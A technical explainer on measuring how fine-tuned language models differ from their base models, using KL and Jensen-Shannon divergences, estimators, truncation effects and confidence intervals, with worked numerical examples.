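# Comparing fine-tuned language models by the divergence of their output distributions

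## What is compared when two models are compared by their output distributions?

The divergence between two language models' output distributions measures how differently the models predict text. A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of every possible next fragment. Given the same text, two models produce two lists of probabilities, and a formula from information theory, usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) or Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, expresses the difference between the lists as one number.

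A typical pair is a base model and a fine-tuned model, which is the base model after further training on a smaller, more specific body of data. Developers often release new models as refinements of earlier ones, and Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that it is often unclear exactly what has changed. A new behaviour may appear only in rare situations that no tester thought to try. Comparing probabilities can reveal changes that generated text misses, because training can make a word a thousand times more likely and still leave it too rare to appear in a tester's sample.

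### From text to a next-token distribution

A language model works on tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The models in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) have vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 tokens. The text so far, meaning the prompt plus any part of a response already written, is the context. For a context x the network computes one score, the logit ℓ(v), for each token v. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

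p(v | x) = exp ℓ(v) / Σ exp ℓ(u), with the sum over every token u in the vocabulary.

The result is the next-token distribution, a list of positive numbers that add up to 1. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, since a constant added to all the logits cancels in the fraction. If the vocabulary held just two tokens and the first logit were 2.2 higher than the second, the probabilities would be 0.9 and 0.1. If the difference were 13.8, the second token would have a probability of about one in a million.

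To write a response, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. A model therefore has a separate output distribution for every context, and two models can be compared fairly at a position only if both have read the same text up to it. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning in this way. The trained model writes the sequences, and both models then compute their distributions at each position of those sequences. The two models should also share a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so that each place in the list stands for the same token in both. A fine-tuned model normally keeps the base model's tokenizer.

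### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its logits. *DivMerge* (Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues, 2026) writes this change as a vector, the weights after training minus the weights before. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts with example responses. It adjusts the weights to maximise the sum of the response tokens' log-probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the response tokens before it (*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, 2026). Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens in a context add up to 1, raising the probability of the desired token lowers the combined probability of the others.

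The training data cover few contexts, but all contexts depend on the same weights, so the effects spill over. A model fine-tuned on documents about cake baking may put extra probability on "cake" in the middle of unrelated text, and Kocher and colleagues build their method on this. They measure the change at a context by the logit difference Δ(v), the fine-tuned model's logit for v minus the base model's. This quantity has a simple relation to the probabilities:

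ln [ p_fine-tuned(v) / p_base(v) ] = Δ(v) − c,

where c is the same for every token in that context and comes from the denominators of the two softmax fractions. The KL divergence is an average of exactly these log-ratios.

### The Kullback-Leibler divergence

Let P and Q be two next-token distributions at the same context. Then

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(v) · ln [ P(v) / Q(v) ], with the sum over the vocabulary.

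Because the weights are P(v), the sum is the average log-ratio over tokens drawn from P. Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms in bits; one bit is 0.693 nats. If two models tokenize text differently, researchers can divide by the text's length in bytes to get bits per byte.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the measure for the statistical problem of discrimination, which means telling two populations apart. On that reading, KL(P, Q) is the average evidence that one token drawn from P gives in favour of P over Q.

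KL is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are equal. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of ln [Q(v)/P(v)] under P, which is −KL, cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of Q(v)/P(v), which is at most ln 1 = 0. KL is zero only if the ratio is the same for all tokens, and P and Q are then equal because both sum to 1.

KL is awkward as a distance, however, because it is asymmetric and unbounded. It is asymmetric because KL(P, Q) weights the log-ratios by P and KL(Q, P) weights them by Q. It is unbounded because the log-ratio for a token that P uses grows without limit as Q's probability for that token approaches zero. Softmax never produces a zero in exact arithmetic, so KL between two full distributions is finite. But storing 100,000 probabilities per position takes a lot of memory, so researchers often keep only the most probable tokens. The discarded tokens then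 have probability zero and KL may be undefined, which is one reason *Sparse but Critical* uses JS.

*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) also uses KL divergence, but computes it over only ten tokens. It takes the ten highest logits that a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, produces for the first token of the answer, renormalises over those ten, and computes the divergence from the pre-trained model. This keeps the noise from thousands of irrelevant tokens out of the result. It can also hide a large drop in a token's probability, because a token that the pre-trained model favoured may not be among the ten if fine-tuning made it very unlikely.

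### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

The JS divergence compares each distribution with their equal mixture, M = ½(P + Q), instead of with the other distribution:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M).

Lin introduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) under this name in 1991. Swapping P and Q does not change its value. JS is bounded because the mixture probability M(v) is always at least half of P(v) and at least half of Q(v). The ratios P(v)/M(v) and Q(v)/M(v) therefore never exceed 2, their logarithms never exceed ln 2, and JS is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. It reaches this value when P and Q have no token in common. If a fair coin toss decides whether a token is drawn from P or Q, JS is the average information that the token gives about the result of the toss, which cannot exceed 1 bit because the toss has only two equally likely results.

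*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* prefers JS because it is symmetric, bounded and numerically stable when two distributions hardly overlap. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that JS summarises the full distributions but discards direction, so a large value does not show which of the two models favours a given token.

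JS is not a metric, because it can violate the triangle inequality, which requires the direct distance between two points to be no greater than the total distance through a third. For example, the JS divergence between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0.693 nats, but the divergences from each to (½, ½) are 0.216 nats, which add up to only 0.43. Taking square roots gives 0.83 for the direct distance and 0.93 for the total through (½, ½), so the inequality holds. Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, introduced a bounded metric that they call a close relative of the JS divergence. *AdaSD* (2025), a paper on faster text generation, cites them for the general result that the square root of JS is a metric. When two distributions are nearly equal, the choice of measure matters little, because JS is about a quarter of KL in either direction and both reduce to the local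 geometry of Fisher information.

### A two-token example

Suppose that only two tokens are in play. Token A opens a polite answer and token B an insult. The fine-tuned model has the distribution P = (0.9, 0.1) and the base model has Q = (0.999999, 0.000001). The contributions of the two tokens, in nats, are these:

| Measure | From token A | From token B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P, Q) | −0.095 | 1.151 | 1.06 |
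| KL(Q, P) | 0.105 | −0.00001 | 0.105 |
| JS(P, Q) | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.036 |

Most of KL(P, Q) comes from the insult. The fine-tuned model produces it one time in ten, with a log-ratio of ln(0.1/0.000001), or 11.5. The polite opening is slightly more probable under Q, which reduces the total a little. In KL(Q, P), the insult's log-ratio is -11.5, but its weight is only one in a million. Nearly all of KL(Q, P) therefore comes from the polite opening, whose log-ratio is about ln(1/0.9), or 0.105.

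If the insult were a thousand times rarer in the base model, KL(P, Q) would rise to 1.75, while the other two values would stay the same to three decimals. With the original probabilities, an observer who wants odds of 20 to 1, or 3 nats of evidence, needs about 3 tokens on average when P is the source and about 28 when Q is.

KL(fine-tuned, base) is therefore sensitive to behaviors that fine-tuning adds, and KL(base, fine-tuned) to behaviors that it removes. If the training had removed the insult instead of adding it, KL(base, fine-tuned) would be 1.06. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses both directions, with KL(base, trained) computed on texts that the base model wrote and KL(trained, base) on texts that the trained model wrote.

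JS is only 0.036 here, about 5 percent of its maximum. The insult again accounts for nearly all of it, but the mixture gives token B a probability of 0.05, so B's log-ratio under P is ln 2 instead of 11.5. JS therefore reflects that a tenth of the probability has moved, but it barely reflects how improbable the insult was before. This is a drawback when looking for a rare new behaviour.

Real vocabularies are far larger, but most of the divergence can still come from a few tokens. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* reports that the top 20 tokens accounted for over 90 percent of the JS divergence in the high-divergence samples inspected. These tokens were the first fragments of content words, not function words such as "the". All these values are for a single token position. Researchers average such per-token divergences over positions and over a fixed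 set of prompts. A response-level divergence instead compares the probabilities of whole responses.

### Other ways to compare two networks

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) divides similarity measures into functional measures, which compare outputs, and representational measures, which compare the activations of internal layers on the same inputs. The survey covers functional measures only for classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of several classes. A language model at a single context fits that description if each token counts as a class. It no longer fits when the model writes a whole response, because each chosen token becomes part of the next input.

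The crudest output measure is the difference in a score such as accuracy. Disagreement, or churn, is the share of inputs on which the two models' most probable answers differ. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained the same image classifier five times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The runs had nearly the same accuracy, about 92 percent, yet pairs of them disagreed on about 8 percent of the images. Even with the same starting weights and data order, non-determinism in the graphics processors alone made runs disagree on 3.7 percent of the images.

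Comparing only the top answers of fine-tuned language models can understate or overstate how much the models differ. In the two-token example, both models rank the polite token first, so disagreement is zero, even though the fine-tuned model opens one answer in ten with an insult. The distributions (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) disagree completely on the top answer, but their KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats. Measures that use the full probabilities avoid both errors, and Klabunde and colleagues list JS among them. These measures require access to the probabilities, which an ordinary chat window does not show.

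Internal representations need more preparation than outputs before they can be compared, because the order of neurons inside a network is arbitrary and two networks may hold the same information in rotated coordinates. One method, orthogonal Procrustes, first rotates one model's activations to match the other's as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance. Outputs should not be aligned this way, because each position in the output list has a fixed meaning. A measure that ignored order would treat two models as equivalent even if each put all its probability on a different token.

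Measures that compare outputs and measures that compare internal layers don't have to agree. If two networks' outputs differ, some internal layer must differ too, unless the last layer accounts for the whole difference. But two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal computations. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that one cannot generally expect the two kinds of measure to correlate. They add that similar outputs on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy.

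### What people use the comparison for

One use is auditing, which means looking for what a fine-tune has changed. *LMdiff* (Strobelt, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) is a tool that displays two models' probabilities token by token. Kocher and colleagues run both models over ordinary web text and count which tokens' logits fine-tuning raises most often. On models with deliberately hidden biases, they found tokens related to about a third of the biases in one pass. They use logit differences rather than KL or JS divergence, which suits auditing because an auditor wants to know what changed and a divergence measures only the size of the change.

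Touayouch and colleagues use the divergence to merge models. They combine several fine-tuned versions of the same base model by scaling each version's weight changes by a coefficient and adding them up. They choose the coefficients that minimise the divergence between the merged model and each fine-tuned model on that model's own task. The procedure needs sample inputs but no correct answers, because the fine-tuned models' distributions serve as the target.

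Tracing a model's origin is a more tentative application. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that the median divergence between a fine-tuned model and its base is smaller than that between random models of the same type. A small divergence could suggest a common origin. But the pairs came from known family relations on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and a difference in medians is not enough to show whether two particular models share an origin.

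Personas, the characters or sets of traits that a model displays, can be compared within a single model. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* runs one model with a prompt that contains an identity and with a neutral prompt, then computes the JS divergence between the two distributions for the first token of the response.

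## How is the divergence computed over a set of prompts?

To average per-token divergences over positions and prompts, researchers usually follow this procedure:

```
for each prompt x in the prompt set:
    start = chat_template(x)
    y     = a response to x          # from a corpus, from P or from Q
    for t = 1, 2, ..., length(y):
        context = start + the first t-1 tokens of y
        p = softmax(logits of model P for context)
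        q = softmax(logits of model Q for context)
        d(t) = KL(p, q)              # or JS(p, q)
    D(x) = average of d(t) over all t
result = average of D(x) over all prompts
```

A chat model expects its prompt in a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Two fine-tuned versions of one base model may use different templates. Prompting both with the same template isolates the effect of the changed weights, while prompting each with its own compares the models as people use them.

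The inner loop takes less compute than it appears to, because a model can read a finished text in a single pass and predict the token at every position from the actual tokens before it. Researchers call this teacher forcing. The last token of y should be the end-of-response token, because two models may assign the same probabilities to every word and still differ in how likely they are to stop.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) gives an example with one model instead of two. It labels the same 75 texts as messages from different speakers in a chat, such as the assistant or the user, and measures how much the label changes the model's predictions. It drops control tokens, such as turn markers, from each distribution and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, because otherwise part of the divergence would only reflect which marker the model expects next. It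 then takes the median KL divergence over the positions in each text and adds up the 75 medians.

### Whose text the models read

The response y can come from a fixed corpus, from either model, or from both. A fixed corpus needs no generation and gives every pair of models the same contexts, but it may contain sentences that neither model would write. *Sparse but Critical* samples 32 responses from the trained model for each problem in a mathematics competition and treats them as text that the base model would have to learn to produce. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) also uses responses written by one of the two models, with prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.

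This choice can change the result a great deal. In the two-token example, the fine-tuned model P opens one answer in ten with an insult, and the base model Q one in a million. Suppose that both continue a polite opening in the same way, but that after an insult the rest of the response adds 20 nats of KL(P, Q). The total then averages 1.06 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.06 nats over responses from P, but stays at 1.06 over responses from Q, because practically none of them contains the insult. Using responses from Q still captures the difference at the first position, where the calculation uses the whole distribution and not only the sampled token, but it doesn't measure what fine-tuning changed after an insult.

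Measuring divergence on shared text also misses an effect that users would notice. When two models write freely, one different word early on gives them different contexts, and their predictions may then differ further. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which compares a model's outputs under differently worded prompt templates, warns that measuring JS over the tokens of a given response keeps these differences from building up. A model can then look consistent across templates even when its generated answers differ.

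### The chain rule for KL

For KL there is one choice of text that gives the average a precise meaning. Let P(y | x) be the probability that model P writes the whole response y to the prompt x. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the same holds for Q. The logarithm turns the products into sums:

ln [ P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ] = Σ ln [ p(y_t | x, y_<t) / q(y_t | x, y_<t) ], with the sum over the positions t.

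Here y_<t stands for the response tokens before position t. The response-level KL is the average of the left-hand side over responses drawn from P. On the right, fix a position t and a beginning y_<t, and average over the next token first. P draws that token from its next-token distribution, so the average log-ratio is exactly the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions in that context. Averaging over the beginnings then gives the chain rule:

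KL(P, Q) = average over y drawn from P of Σ KL( p(· | x, y_<t), q(· | x, y_<t) ).

The response-level divergence is the expected sum of the per-token divergences along responses sampled from P. *Sparse but Critical* proves this in its appendix, and *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) bases its estimator on this result.

To compute the response-level KL(P, Q), the responses must be sampled from P, the model named first. In the insult example, this divergence is 3.06 nats. The 1.06 nats measured on Q's responses is not the response-level KL in either direction, because the divergence at each position weights tokens by P's probabilities, while the contexts are sampled from Q. Computing KL(Q, P) requires sampling from Q and also reversing the divergence at each position. An average over a fixed corpus doesn't equal a response-level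 divergence either, unless the corpus happens to resemble one model's responses.

The chain rule also shows that response-level KL depends strongly on response length. Kempf and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, averaged 496 tokens per response, while a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice averaged 68. If the per-token KL were 0.1 nats everywhere in both directions, the response-level KL would be 6.8 nats with the fine-tuned model first and 49.6 nats with the original first. A response-level value is therefore hard to interpret unless the response lengths are reported with it.

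### Why JS does not add up in the same way

No such rule holds for the ordinary JS divergence. At the response level, JS compares P and Q with the mixture M(y) = ½P(y) + ½Q(y). In the coin-toss picture of JS, the toss now decides which model writes the entire response. After the first few tokens, the two models are no longer equally likely to be the writer. If h is the beginning of the response, the mixture's next-token distribution is

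m(· | h) = α p(· | h) + (1 − α) q(· | h), where α = P(h) / (P(h) + Q(h)).

The weight α is the probability, given the text so far, that P generated it. It equals ½ before the first token and usually moves away from ½ afterwards. The per-token JS instead uses an equal mixture at every position, as if one of the two models were picked at random again before each token.

*Sparse but Critical* derives the exact decomposition. The response-level JS is the expected sum, over responses drawn from the mixture M, of a skewed JS divergence at each position:

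α KL(p, m) + (1 − α) KL(q, m).

This equals the ordinary JS only where α = ½, but the paper's experiments use ordinary JS at every position. This is reasonable for finding the positions where two models differ, but the average of these values is not the response-level JS divided by the number of tokens.

A small example shows how far apart the quantities can be. Suppose that there are two possible tokens and that, at every position and whatever came before, P has the probabilities (0.6, 0.4) and Q has (0.4, 0.6). In nats, the divergences for responses of different lengths are these:

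| Tokens in the response | Average per-token JS | Sum of per-token JS | Response-level JS | Response-level KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.201 | 0.171 | 0.811 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 2.01 | 0.636 | 8.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 20.1 | 0.693 | 81.1 |

The response-level JS levels off near its maximum of ln 2, or 0.693, as the response gets longer. If eight of the first ten tokens are the one that P favours, the odds are already 11 to 1 that P generated the response. The next token adds little to what an observer knows, so its skewed JS is small. After 1,000 tokens, an observer would almost never misidentify the model.

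As responses get longer, the response-level JS approaches ln 2 (about 0.69) for any two models that keep differing, even slightly. It stays lower only if the models agree on nearly everything after some point. This makes it a poor way to rank pairs of models, because a slight change of style and a complete change of character may both score about 0.69. The average per-token JS does not saturate like this, which is probably why researchers report it.

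A researcher can estimate the response-level JS divergence by sampling the same number of responses from each model. For each response y to a prompt x, let L = ln [ P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ]. The estimate is the mean of two averages: ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−L)) over the responses from P, and ln 2 − ln(1 + e^L) over the responses from Q.

### First token or all tokens

The method that takes the least compute compares output distributions only at the first token of the response. It requires no generated text, so there is no need to choose whose text to use. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* uses this method because its experiment replaces internal activations one layer at a time and would otherwise have to generate a full response for every layer and every sample.

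By the chain rule, the response-level KL is the first-token KL plus other non-negative terms, so it can never be smaller than the first-token KL. The same is true of JS, because α is exactly ½ at the first token. A large first-token divergence is therefore good evidence that the distributions over responses differ, but a small one is only weak evidence that they are similar, since two models may start an answer with the same word and then continue differently.

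*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* computes KL on the first token, which suits its factual questions with short answers. It also restricts the comparison to questions that the pre-trained model could already answer reliably, and to completions in which the answer appears near the beginning. In responses to open-ended questions, the word of interest may come later.

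### Averages, medians and weights

If all positions count, the result depends on how they are averaged. The procedure above averages within each response and then over prompts, so every prompt has the same weight. Pooling all tokens gives every token the same weight, which lets long responses dominate. Suppose one prompt yields a refusal of 10 tokens with an average divergence of 0.5 nats, and another yields an essay of 990 tokens with an average of 0.01 nats. The average by prompt is 0.255 nats and the average by token is 0.015 nats. Both are valid. The average by prompt measures how much the models differ on a typical request, and the average by token measures how much they differ at a typical point in their output.

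*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* uses the median divergence across positions, so a few extreme values have little effect on the result. The median would be risky for a fine-tuned model whose changes are concentrated at a few positions, because it is near zero whenever the two models agree at more than half of the positions, however much they differ at the others.

Kempf and colleagues weight the positions for a different purpose, to find where two models confidently disagree. They divide the KL at each position by the sum of the two distributions' entropies. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so the division lowers the score of positions where both models are uncertain. They then generate 20 continuations from each model at each of the highest-scoring positions. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the differences were mostly in formatting.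 At one position, one version opened a formula with two dollar signs in all 20 continuations and the other with a single dollar sign in all 20. A high divergence at a position thus shows that the models predict different tokens there, but the difference may be unimportant.

Some work averages the distributions before computing the divergence. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025), a study of how models classify political posts, averages the next-token distributions over all tokens of an output, then computes the JS between two types of prompt. This makes it possible to compare outputs with different wording or length, whose positions don't correspond, but averaging can cancel differences. If P assigns probability 1 to "yes" at the first position and "no" at the second, and Q does the reverse, the JS is ln 2 at both positions but zero between the averaged distributions. Because JS is convex,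 averaging the distributions first never gives a higher value than averaging the JS across positions, so values from the two methods should not be compared directly.

### Temperature

Text-generation programs usually divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax function. A temperature below 1 concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 spreads it out. The divergence between the same two models therefore depends on the temperature. For the polite opening and the insult, KL(P, Q) is 0.27 nats at temperature 0.5, 1.06 at temperature 1 and 1.17 at temperature 2. At very high temperatures, all distributions approach uniform and the divergence approaches zero.

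Temperature 1 is the default because it leaves the trained distributions unchanged. A different value makes sense if users will run the models with it. The program that samples the responses and the program that computes the divergences must use the same temperature for the chain rule to hold.

### When only the top probabilities are available

Companies that offer a model through an API often return only the log-probabilities of the most probable tokens, and Kempf and colleagues worked with the top 20. Truncating the distributions of open models can save memory, but it may not save computing time. In *JuDi* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, computing the KL over the full vocabulary was 1.8 times faster than the fastest truncated version, because selecting the top tokens took longer than summing all the terms.

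There are several ways to handle the missing tokens. One is to treat them as a single token, "anything else", whose probability is whatever remains:

KL_k(P, Q) = Σ P(v) ln [ P(v) / Q(v) ] + P_rest ln [ P_rest / Q_rest ], where the sum runs over the k retained tokens.

*Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that this value never exceeds the true KL. The true KL exceeds it by P_rest times the KL between the two models' distributions within the remaining tokens. The paper describes both factors as small, which is plausible when the retained tokens cover nearly all the probability.

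But the second factor can be large when fine-tuning has added something rare. Suppose both models give the usual polite opening a probability of 0.9. P assigns the remaining 0.1 to the insult, while Q assigns nearly all of it to another polite opening and only 10⁻⁶ to the insult. With k = 1, both models assign 0.9 to the retained token and 0.1 to the rest, so the truncated KL is zero. The true KL is about 0.1 × 11.5 = 1.15 nats.

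When both models are accessed through APIs, their lists may contain different tokens. A safe solution is to keep only the tokens that appear on both lists and merge all other tokens into one category. The result is still a lower bound on the true KL, because merging tokens cannot increase the divergence.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compares only the top tokens, although the full distributions are available. It merges the two models' lists of their top 20, 50 or 100 tokens, rescales both distributions over the merged list so that they sum to 1, and computes the JS divergence. Merging the lists keeps tokens that only one model favours. Because of the rescaling, however, the result can be higher or lower than the true divergence. Suppose the merged list holds half of the probability in both models. The rescaled divergence is then twice the true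 one if the models disagree only on tokens in the list, and zero if they disagree only on tokens outside it.

Using only one model's list of top tokens is riskier. *KDRL* (2025), a paper on training a student model to imitate a teacher, describes an approximation that keeps the teacher's top K logits and sets the rest to minus infinity. KL(student, teacher) is then infinite unless the program leaves the discarded tokens out of the sum.

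*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) removes the bias by adding a sampled term to the sum. It computes the terms of the top k tokens exactly, then samples one token from P and adds that token's log-ratio if it lies outside the top k, or zero otherwise. On average, the sampled term equals the missing part of the KL. The method works for any choice of retained tokens, and according to the paper, choosing the top k only reduces the noise. It requires the sampled token's probability under both models, even when one model ranks that token very low.

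Truncation can also be deliberate. Many programs use top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach probability p. *Sparse but Critical* generates text with p = 0.7 and computes JS on the truncated distributions, so that the result reflects what the models can produce under that setting. The pattern of divergences was similar with p = 0.8 or 0.9, and with JS computed on estimates of the full distributions, but these checks concern the typical position. In the two-token example, both models would keep only the polite opening at p = 0.7, so their JS would be exactly zero. This kind of truncation therefore removes the rare new behaviour that an audit may be looking for.

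### Estimating the response-level KL from samples

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so every response-level value is an estimate from samples. The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo, draws M responses from P and averages their log-ratios ln [ P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ]. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, but it is noisy and can be negative even though the true KL cannot. In the two-token example, the true KL is 1.06, but a sample of one token gives −0.105 nine times out of ten and 11.5 one time out of ten.

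A common way to reduce the noise is to add a control variate, a quantity that averages to zero and tends to cancel the noise. For KL, this quantity is r − 1, where r = Q(y | x)/P(y | x), and it is added to each log-ratio. Each term is then non-negative, because ln r never exceeds r − 1. This version is often called k3 in training code. *KDRL* points out that its gradient is biased even though its value is not, which matters for training but not for measurement.

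Amini and colleagues propose a different remedy, a Rao-Blackwellized estimator, which replaces a random quantity with its exact average wherever that average is available. At each position of a sampled response, plain Monte Carlo uses the log-ratio of the sampled token. The new estimator uses the full KL between the two next-token distributions, which is the average of that log-ratio over all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities under P. This is the inner loop of the procedure at the start of this section, with text sampled from P and the values summed over positions instead of averaged.

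Amini and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased and that its variance never exceeds that of plain Monte Carlo. The estimate is also never negative, since each term is a KL divergence. Some noise remains, because the sampled responses still determine which contexts enter the calculation. The estimator adds only modest computation, because the model already has to compute the full distribution at each position to sample from it.

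They tested the estimators on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in a version fine-tuned on film reviews from the site IMDB. This was the reference model Q. To obtain P, they trained it further to write positive reviews, using direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. They took 512 reviews, cut each after 2 to 8 tokens to make a prompt, and drew 4,000 continuations from P for each prompt. Then they split the continuations into groups of 1, 5 or 10 and computed every estimator on each group. The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation:

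| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Control variate, weight 1 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Control variate, best weight | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

With one response per prompt, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator had about half the variance of plain Monte Carlo, so plain Monte Carlo would need about twice as many responses for the same precision. This gain is useful and takes almost no extra computation, but plain Monte Carlo was already precise to about 2 percent. The standard deviations appear to describe the average over all 512 prompts. For a single prompt, they would be about 23 times larger (the square root of 512), or about 3.6 nats for plain Monte Carlo with one response. The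 choice of estimator therefore matters most when a researcher wants a value for each prompt.

The control variate with weight 1, the usual setting in training code, did much worse than no control variate. Amini and colleagues trace the noise to negative reviews, which Q often generates and P hardly ever does. When P does generate one, the ratio Q(y | x)/P(y | x) is very large. They attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability.

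Rare samples can produce the same pattern without rounding error. If we reverse the two-token example and estimate KL(Q, P) from tokens sampled from Q, the true value is 0.105. The polite opening gives an estimate of 0.005, and the insult gives about 100,000 but appears only one time in a million. Although the estimator is unbiased, nearly every experiment of realistic size would give a value about 20 times too low with no sign of trouble, whereas plain Monte Carlo would give 0.105.

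Amini and colleagues also used both methods inside reinforcement learning, where a KL term keeps the trained model close to its starting point. They trained 18 models with each method. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76 percent were trained with the Rao-Blackwellized method.

### Confidence intervals

The standard deviations in the table measure only the noise from sampling responses to a fixed set of 512 prompts. The average also depends on which prompts were drawn, and in practice this is often the larger source of uncertainty. The usual way to estimate it is the bootstrap, which means drawing n prompts with replacement from the original n, averaging their values of D(x), and repeating this a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95 percent of these averages is a 95 percent confidence interval. With many prompts, it is close to the original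 average plus or minus 1.96 s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of D(x) over the prompts. If s is 0.3 nats, 100 prompts give an interval of about ±0.06 nats.

A confidence interval for the divergence should be computed by resampling prompts, not tokens. Tokens in one response share a topic, a style and a history, so 500 of them carry much less information than 500 independent observations, and an interval that treats them as independent will be far too narrow. Responses to the same prompt aren't independent either, so they should be resampled together. For example, *Sparse but Critical* uses 32 responses to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, which gives 960 responses but only 30 prompts. Sampling more responses per problem reduces the sampling noise within each problem but not the variation between problems.

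Kempf and colleagues apply this principle to the rate of a behaviour, but not to their KL values. To test whether a fine-tuned model assumed the user was a woman, they drew 200 responses per model to each of 57 prompts and computed confidence intervals over the prompts.

To compare two fine-tuned models with the same base, it helps to take the difference between their divergences on each prompt and resample those differences. Some prompts produce high values for every model, and this shared variation cancels in the difference. A confidence interval computed by any method applies only to prompts of the same kind as those in the set, so one computed from mathematics problems gives no information about requests for personal advice.

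### Models with different tokenizers

All per-token calculations require the models to share a tokenizer, and models from different developers usually don't. One model may treat a word as a single token where the other splits it into three, so their token positions don't line up and their distributions cover different sets of tokens.

Plain Monte Carlo still works approximately when the models have different tokenizers, because it needs only the total log-probability of each response. One can sample a response from P, tokenize the text with each model's own tokenizer, and add up the token log-probabilities under each model. The result is approximate because a text can usually be tokenized in more than one way, and the total includes only one of them. Log-likelihood vectors, which are used to compare many models at once, use the same totals. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator cannot be used here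 because it compares complete next-token distributions.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) repeatedly asks models for one-word answers, such as a number or a colour, and compares the frequencies of the answers. Before counting, it removes punctuation, converts text to lowercase, converts Arabic-Indic and Chinese numerals to Latin digits, and maps colour words in different languages to common codes. The distance between two models is the JS divergence in bits, averaged over all test conditions in which both gave at least 10 valid answers. This requires neither a shared tokenizer nor log-probabilities, so it works with models that offer only a text interface, but it excludes models whose reasoning phase cannot be turned off.

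Estimating answer frequencies from small samples also biases JS upward. Two sets of answers from the same model will differ by chance, and because JS cannot be negative, these differences do not average out to zero. For K equally likely answers and n samples from each model, the expected JS between two identical models is roughly (K − 1)/(4n) nats. With 5 possible answers, that is about 0.1 nats (0.14 bits) at the minimum of 10 samples and 0.01 nats at 100 samples.

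## How are many models compared at once, and how large is a large divergence?

Estimating KL from sampled responses takes a lot of computation when there are many models, because every model has to score the responses of every other model. With 1,018 models there are 517,653 pairs. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) instead has each model score the same 10,000 texts, so no model has to generate any. The log-probabilities a model assigns to these texts form its log-likelihood vector, and the distance between two models' vectors gives an estimate of their KL divergence.

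### Texts as coordinates

The texts came from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, computer code, scientific papers and other writing. The researchers cut the documents into chunks of at most 1,024 bytes and drew 10,000 of them at random, averaging 972 bytes each. They took 1,000 frequently downloaded models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from a public leaderboard and added 18 from the company DeepSeek.

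Scoring all the texts with a 7-billion-parameter model took about 10 minutes on one GPU. At that rate, scoring them with every model in the collection takes about a week. Each new model adds 10 minutes because the other models' vectors stay the same, so the total scoring time grows linearly with the number of models. Comparing the models still requires subtracting each pair of vectors, but each subtraction takes almost no time compared with running a model.

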